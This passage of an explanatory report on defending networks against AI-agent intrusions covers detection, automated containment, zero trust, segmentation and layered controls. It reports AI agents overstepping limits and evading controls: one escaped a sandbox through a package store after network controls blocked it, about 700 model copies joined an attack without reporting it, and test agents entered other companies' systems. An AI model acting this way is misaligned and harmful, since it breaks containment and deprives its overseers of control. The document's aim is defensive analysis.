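Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and each failure could have exposed the agents. Repeated attempts raise the chance of detection just as they raise the chance of a successful attack. If each failed action has a 1 in 2,000 chance of making somebody look, 10,000 failures give a 99.3% chance that somebody will.

As with attacks, this assumes that the attempts are independent. If no rule covers a kind of failure, the agent can repeat it indefinitely without anyone noticing. SANS, a security training organisation, observes that the agents' reconnaissance at Hugging Face appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for alerting a person. Suppose the monitoring software gives a failed request two points and pages an analyst at 100. If it scores each request separately, it will never page anyone, but if it adds up the points for each account, it will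 page the analyst at the fiftieth failure, after about nine minutes at 11 seconds a request. However, Hugging Face's intruders worked from many short-lived environments, so the software would also have had to recognise that apparently separate sources were part of one attack.

Agents may give defenders more failed attempts to count than a careful human attacker would. Kudelski Security points out that an agent told to attack a single system quietly may still attack others if that seems to help with its goal. An agent may try every target, including those an experienced attacker would know to avoid.

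The same failures make it harder to reconstruct what happened. SC Media notes that the successful attack path at Hugging Face was hidden among thousands of failed actions. SANS adds that the logs were full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware. It recommends rebuilding affected systems from clean copies instead of trying to establish every step an agent took. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines while it reconstructed the attack.

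SANS also held a panel on the incident, where experts disagreed about how much it changes. Joshua Wright thought the real warning was that the attack involved nothing new.

### Cutting off access before anyone decides

In automated containment, software disables an account, ends its sessions or isolates a machine as soon as an alert meets certain conditions, and a person reviews the decision afterwards. In the backup example, this would have cut off the intruder at about 02:20 instead of 03:40. It would have been too slow to stop a 27-second breakout.

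False alarms make it hard to let software cut off intruders automatically, because intruders are so rare. Suppose people and programs start 20,000 login sessions a day at a company, and an intruder starts one every 50 days, which makes one bad session in a million. If the software cuts off 95% of intruders and 0.1% of honest sessions, then over 50 days it will cut off about 1,000 honest sessions and, most likely, the one intruder.

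Containment may still be worthwhile. If each false alarm costs $60 in lost work and help-desk time, 1,000 of them cost $60,000, so containment pays as long as stopping an intruder saves more than about $63,000 on average. But if one false alarm in a hundred disables an important service account, such as the one that processes orders, and costs $20,000, the total rises to about $260,000, and stopping an intruder has to save more than $273,000.

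The company could exempt its important service accounts from containment, which would save most of the money, but those are the accounts an intruder most wants. It could instead require two different signals before acting. If each signal wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sessions and the two are independent, both will wrongly flag one in a million, or one every 50 days. The software would still catch about 90% of intruders, and nearly half of its containments would be correct. In practice the signals are seldom independent. When the finance team closes the accounts at the end of a quarter, it works odd hours and downloads a lot of files, and both look suspicious.

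Containment can also look successful when it is incomplete. In the study that Tech Jacks Solutions summarises, 51% of the machines later confirmed as infected were ones that security software had already marked as dealt with. An analyst who sees that label has good reason to move on to the next alert.

Another option is to hold back only the risky action. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review actions that need extra permissions before they run, and block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI already knew that these records contained an attack, so the tests don't show how often the reviewer would interrupt honest work. But a false alarm would hold up only one action, not a whole account.

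CyberScoop complains that human approval steps slow defenders down, while attackers can speed up by using more computing power. But approval steps also prevent mistakes, and how serious those mistakes would be depends on what the software is about to stop. OpenAI can pause a test whenever staff are unsure, because pausing usually just delays a result. A hospital would need to be much surer before automatically disconnecting the account its wards use to look up prescriptions.

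## Defences that do not depend on the attacker running out of time

A hospital that hesitates to disconnect an account automatically can still limit what the account may do. If the account for looking up prescriptions has no permission to open payroll, an intruder who steals it can't open payroll either, however many requests he sends and whether or not anyone has noticed him.

### Slowing an intruder and refusing one

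Many security measures work by making an attack tedious. The Networking Nerd's *Friction as a Network Security Concept* gives the traditional reasoning that attackers who meet more resistance are more likely to give up or set off an alarm. This is sound against people, who may well switch to another target after a few hours of dull work, but an agent keeps going.

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) distinguishes hard barriers from measures that rely on friction, because the latter are "much less effective against an adversary that can grind through tedious steps" (quoted by SaltData).

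If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A control that slows an intruder lowers n, the number of attempts he can make before somebody stops him, but AI agents raise it again. A control that refuses a whole class of requests makes p zero for that class, so the chance of success stays zero however many attempts he makes.

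| Measure | What the intruder gets by trying again | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlisted address | Eventually, the address | Slows |
| Confusing network layout | A gradually better map | Slows |
| Waiting time after a wrong password | More guesses, only later | Slows |
| Missing permission | The same refusal | Refuses |
| Blocked connection between two machines | The same refusal | Refuses |
| Fix for a known software flaw | The same refusal, for that flaw | Refuses |

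Some measures are harder to classify as stopping an attacker or only slowing one. A long random key technically only slows an attacker who guesses, because each guess has some chance of being right. But if there are 10^48 possible keys, trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 3 × 10^28 years, so in practice the key stops guessing from working. The effect of a download limit depends on its size and on how many accounts the intruder controls. At 100 files a day per account, copying a million files takes 27 years with one account but less than 17 months with 20.

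An instruction telling an agent to stay out of a system can slow an attack but not block it, though many companies probably treat it as a block. The agent usually obeys, but each new task is another chance for it to disobey, and a company with hundreds of agents gives them many chances. If the agent's account has no permission to enter the system, it doesn't matter whether the agent obeys.

Slowing an intruder is still useful if someone responds in time to stop the attack. In Tracebit's tests, deception delayed the strongest agent by more than an hour, which is enough for a company that responds within 20 minutes but not for one that waits until after the weekend.

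### One request under zero trust

Zero trust tries to put a refusing control in front of every internal system. Suppose an engineer is repairing a fault in the billing program and asks to read a customer's invoices. Her request goes to a gateway, which needs five answers before it lets her through:

1. **Who is asking?** The gateway checks the token she received when she logged in with her passkey that morning.
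2. **From what device?** Her laptop proves that it holds a key stored in its hardware. The company's inventory lists it as a company laptop with current updates.
3. **For which resource?** She wants to read one customer's invoices. Changing them, or reading everybody's, would be a different request.
4. **Under what policy?** A central program, the policy decision point, looks for a rule that allows this. It finds one that lets engineers read an affected customer's invoices while a billing fault is open.
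5. **For how long?** The program grants 15 minutes. After that, the gateway has to ask again.

If no rule matches, she gets nothing. The invoice service accepts connections only from the gateway, so she can't go around it.

Suppose an intruder has copied her token. If he uses it from his own machine, he fails the device check, however many times he tries. If he controls her laptop with malware, he passes the check and can read the same customer's invoices until somebody fixes the fault. Zero trust still makes the theft much smaller, because he can't open payroll or the invoices of the company's other 19,999 customers.

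The same checks can apply to a company's own agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA, Britain's NCSC and the Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, recommends that a central policy system approve or refuse each request an agent makes. In its hypothetical example, a company instead checks a customer-support agent's permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses, and the agent keeps relying on its old permissions. The attacker can then manage customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

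In another of its examples, someone outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write almost anywhere, so it deletes the logs. A check on the agent alone would have approved the request. This is another instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem, so the policy also has to consider the person making the request.

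Writing such policies for agents is an unsolved problem. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. A payroll program reads the same few tables every month, but an agent that answers staff questions might need almost any document. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user may have no right to see the combined answer.

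*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. In November, NIST was still asking for comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI is short for "super intelligence"). Companies are therefore writing these rules without a finished NIST guide. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A company whose agents already change its source code has gone well beyond this advice.

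### Smaller networks and smaller permissions

Segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks connections between the parts unless a rule allows them. In a network of 2,000 systems with no internal barriers, an intruder on one system can try to connect to the other 1,999. If the company divides the network into 40 segments of 50 systems each, the intruder can try only 49, or about 2.5% as many.

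In practice, the segments need some connections because staff in every segment use the same email and login services. Each shared service is a possible route between segments. An intruder who takes over a service that all 40 segments can reach may regain access to most of the 1,999 systems.

Least privilege limits what an attacker can do on each system he reaches. In the PaperCut campaign, GreyNoise saw three routes from the print server to full control of a network. One was open where the company ran PaperCut on the server that controls everyone's accounts, or under an account with full control of the network. Breaking into PaperCut then gave the agents control of the whole network. Printing doesn't need that much access, and giving PaperCut its own server and an account with few privileges would have closed this route. Another route depended on two flaws, catalogued in 2021, that the victims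 had never fixed.

### Why two attacks failed

In the Unit 42 intrusion, agents had collected administrator credentials and tokens from across the company, but they could not plant backdoors in the files that define its cloud systems. Cruz and colleagues credit "hard branch-protection controls" with stopping them. A branch is a line of development in a code repository, and a protected branch accepts only changes that meet set conditions, usually including approval by someone other than the author.

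Speed does not help an agent get past a rule that requires a signature it can't supply, even if it can write a thousand changes in an hour. Stolen credentials may not help either, unless the thief also has a second person's credential or can switch the rule off. Cruz and colleagues therefore recommend making the rule immutable, so that even an administrator can't switch it off. That seems particularly wise for this victim, because the attacker had its main administrator credentials.

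Requiring approval for a code change protects only the steps that come after the approval. On 13 July, the agents inside Hugging Face's network changed a private repository and opened a draft request to have a change accepted. OpenAI reports that nobody accepted the change and that it never reached a product. But opening the request had already made Hugging Face's build system run a small program for the agents without a reviewer's approval, because build systems commonly test a change before anyone reviews it.

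An agent can also get past a human reviewer by making repeated requests. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in a hundred, an agent that submits 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The reviewer then only slows the agent. To prevent this, the company can block an account after a few rejected requests, which also gives the reviewer a reason to reject the third odd request instead of interpreting it charitably.

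The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They suggest that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. For actions with moderate stakes, they would accept approval by several agents. This looks like the weakest part of their advice, because several copies of one model are closer to one reviewer than to several. At OpenAI, about 700 copies joined an attack and none reported it.

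A different kind of control, a web application firewall, seems to have stopped the PaperCut attacker at one server. Such a firewall reads each web request before the server does and discards those that look like attacks. Eight and a half hours after the full campaign began, the agents tried a server that appeared vulnerable but was behind a firewall run by Cloudflare. The attack failed, GreyNoise reports, presumably because the request never reached PaperCut.

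A web firewall is a borderline control. It blocks attacks that it recognises, however often they are repeated, but an agent might find a form of the request that it doesn't recognise. GreyNoise doesn't report how hard the agents tried. They had hundreds of easier servers to attack, so they had little reason to persist with this one. The case is good evidence that a web firewall helps against an attacker working through a long list, but weak evidence that it helps against one targeting a particular company. PaperCut's own fix was the better protection because it removed the flaw.

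### When layers multiply and when they add

No company should rely on a single control, since any of them may have a flaw. Suppose an intruder has to get past three independent controls, and each fails one time in ten. All three fail together one time in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Whether the result is reassuring depends on what "one time in ten" means. If it means that one company in ten has set up each control wrongly, then one company in a thousand has all three wrong, and the other 999 are safe from this attack however often the intruder tries.

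It could also mean that each control has a permanent flaw, which one attempt in ten hits by chance. Every company is then vulnerable to an intruder who has enough time. If the intruder has to get past all three controls in a single attempt, he needs 1,000 attempts on average, which takes a hundred agents ten minutes if each makes one attempt a minute.

An attacker who faces three controls, each of which lets through one attempt in ten, needs 30 attempts on average if he can keep what he has gained, as he usually can. After getting past the first control, he stays on the machine he has reached and starts on the second. He would need 1,000 attempts on average if he had to start again after every failure. To force him to start again, somebody has to notice him between layers and remove him. Detection and refusal therefore depend on each other more than multiplying the odds suggests.

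Sharing is just as damaging. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the intruder finds one administrator credential that switches off all three controls. The chance that he gets through is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or 5.1%, about 51 times worse than before. A fourth control that the same credential can switch off would reduce this only to 5.0%. Giving each control its own administrator credential would take it most of the way back to 0.1%, for much less money.

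OpenAI's test environment had several layers of defence, but the sandboxes and the network controls around them both depended on the package store being secure. On 9 July the network controls blocked an agent that tried to get out. According to OpenAI, the agent then went through the package store, which the controls had to allow so that the sandboxes could fetch software. The store was also a security measure, because it meant the sandboxes did not have to contact public software sites directly.

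The store also shows how a system with a permanent flaw can appear to block attacks. After OpenAI rebuilt it, agents made three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it on 6 July, and all three failed. Someone who tested the repair that afternoon might have concluded that it worked, but about 35 hours after those failures, the agents were on the public internet.

OpenAI now calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. It argues that agents would have to get around all of them simultaneously, which is slightly too optimistic because intruders who keep the access they gain can get past the layers one at a time. But the changes it describes do address the layers' dependence on each other. It is putting separate network barriers in the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure,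 and adding controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own barriers.

### Testing with the company's own agents

A control that blocked every attempt in January may let one through in June because an engineer opened a connection for a weekend migration and forgot to close it, or because two harmless changes by different teams combined to create a security hole. OpenAI recommends that companies continuously use their own agents to attack their networks. The agents try to violate invariants, which are conditions that should always hold, such as that no machine in the test network can reach the payroll database.

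If a company hires testers once a year, a new vulnerability stays open for an average of six months before they arrive, compared with 12 hours if agents test every night. Nightly testing costs $18,250 a year at $50 a run, which is about what the fastest run on AISI's hardest range cost. Human testers would charge far more for the same schedule.

A company that tests its own security with AI agents is likely to find many of the holes that an attacker's agents would find, because the attacker can rent the same models. This is an unusual case in which the similarity between copies of a model helps the defender. The attacker may prefer a different model, which is a reason to test with more than one.

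Testing agents can miss holes, so a night without findings does not prove that the network is secure. The tests can also do damage. An agent told to attack the network may overload a fragile service or enter another company's systems, as models from several AI companies did in 2026, so the company has to contain its testers about as carefully as it would contain an intruder. Somebody also has to fix what the agents find, and a team that can fix five holes a week gains little from a list that grows by 30. OpenAI says its first assessments run through its existing security teams and that continuous testing by agents is still to come.

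### Costs and adoption

These defences are harder to apply to older systems. A factory program from 2005 may accept one shared password and have no way to check a device. The company can put a gateway in front of it, but the program still trusts everything that gets past the gateway. One forgotten connection that bypasses the gateway is enough to undo that protection, much as AT&T's unguarded link nearly did in 1988.

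Strict rules also block legitimate requests. Suppose 1,000 employees each make 200 requests a day, and the policy wrongly blocks one in 2,000. At 15 minutes each, those 100 daily interruptions take up 25 hours, or about three people's working day. Staff complain, and the quickest fix is to loosen the rule. After a few years of such exceptions, the network may be much the same as it was before the company adopted zero trust.

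A small security team probably can't write and maintain careful rules for 2,000 systems. It would do better to start with the few whose compromise could ruin the company, such as the backups, the build system and the service that controls everyone's accounts.

The controls have flaws too. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the security company Check Point found a gap in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked ordinary web connections but let out another kind of traffic, which could have carried users' data. A company that tested only web connections would have missed the gap. OpenAI fixed it in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it.

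Surveys suggest that most companies have started adopting zero trust but few have finished. The research firm Gartner (2024) reported that 63% of organisations had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy, typically covering half of their systems or less. Gartner's *Top 3 Recommendations From the 2024 State of Zero-Trust Adoption Survey* (2024) reports that most of these strategies reduced overall risk by a quarter or less, and that companies should expect higher costs and a need for more staff. The 63% may be too high for organisations in general, because Gartner describes its 303 respondents as security leaders whose organisations had a zero-trust strategy or planned one.

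Universal zero-trust network access means checking every user's access to every application in the same way, wherever the user is. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Zero Trust Report* (2026), 82% of respondents call it essential and 17% have fully implemented it. Respondents rate the effectiveness of their own zero trust at six out of ten. Cybersecurity Insiders produced the report with HPE, which sells networking equipment and gains if the gap between the 82% and the 17% looks wide. The 17% and the earlier 63% come from surveys that count different things, so the difference does not mean that companies have gone backwards.

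Security Point Break (2026) cites a survey for the software company Zoho in which only 11.6% of organisations could confirm with confidence who accesses what, when and why. Nearly 40% had effectively no such overview. Zoho, too, has products to sell in this area, but even if the true share were three times as high, most companies could not yet answer the first question in the invoice example for all their systems, let alone write a policy.

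### How new the problem is

Security experts disagree about how much of this agents have changed. In its July diary on the Hugging Face attack, SANS Internet Storm Center argued that only the speed and autonomy were new, and that the remedies are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code, least privilege and short-lived credentials. It wrote that AI was changing the economics of attacks but not how they fundamentally work. Jack Cable similarly told Sabin that the models mostly exploit kinds of weakness that defenders have "known about for decades" and know how to prevent.

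OpenAI describes the same events as "a dramatic shift in offensive attacker capability" that requires urgent upgrades. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, is closer to OpenAI's view. It concludes that basic security hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents, and that companies should treat every agent as a privileged insider and place firm limits on it.

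The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. OpenAI also writes that agents don't change the rules of intrusion and that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication are as vital as ever. SANS accepts that the speed is new. They still disagree about whether a company that followed the old advice to the usual standard is still safe.

OpenAI has the better case on that question, though it has an obvious interest in its models seeming powerful. Under the usual standard, a company could segment most of its network, give most accounts modest permissions and fix most flaws within a month, and a human intruder would often run out of patience before finding the gaps. An agent that tries everything will find more of them. SANS also supported its calm view with benchmarks in which the strongest models solved roughly 10–20% of exploitation tasks. OpenAI has since reported that,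 over many attempts, models solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (78%) at least once. These are different measures, but the higher one is closer to the situation of an attacker who can keep trying.

However, SANS is right about what to buy. The public cases show no need for a new kind of product, and a frightened company could easily spend its budget on one and leave its print server with full control of the network. GreyNoise watched agents break into 395 organisations and also concluded that ordinary hardening still matters.

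### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla's April 2026 release of Firefox contained 271 fixes for flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview, more than 20 times the team's monthly average. Some of the flaws had survived decades of human review. Attackers can no longer use any of them against an updated browser.

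Formal verification goes further than finding flaws one at a time. Someone states a property that a program should have and writes a mathematical proof of it that a computer can check. Doing this by hand takes an enormous amount of work, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models could greatly reduce that work. A model may write many wrong proofs before a correct one, but this does little harm because the computer rejects the wrong ones.

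A proof of this kind is one of the purest refusing controls. If it shows that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, an attacker could try inputs within that limit indefinitely without causing such a crash. But a proof covers only the stated property. It would not have helped against the leaked tokens at Hugging Face or the hard-coded passwords in the Unit 42 case, where the software worked as its makers intended but the attacker was using someone else's credentials.

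Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that neither side will have a permanent advantage and argues that much depends on whether people can find, verify and patch a given flaw. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, is more pessimistic. It argues that the central danger is defenders failing to keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. A hospital, for example, has to hold a change-approval meeting before it lets an agent repair its network, a delay that a criminal using an agent to attack the network doesn't face.

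The British government seems to think AI could favour either attackers or defenders. The NCSC has warned that advanced AI could shift the balance towards attackers, Futurescot reports. The government's response is Cyber Shield, a July 2026 plan in which some agents would look for weaknesses in the country's systems and others would defend them. At that stage the plan was a vision and a call for partners, so it doesn't yet show which side is winning.

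The gains probably depend on how quickly the owner of a system can change it. Mozilla can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to users within days, and each fix protects everyone who installs it. PaperCut's maker warned its customers four days before the attack, but hundreds of them were still exposed. If a former employee wrote an internal booking tool, there may be nobody to send a fix. A company can already ask an agent to find the flaws in such a tool, and perhaps to repair them, but only if it knows the tool exists.
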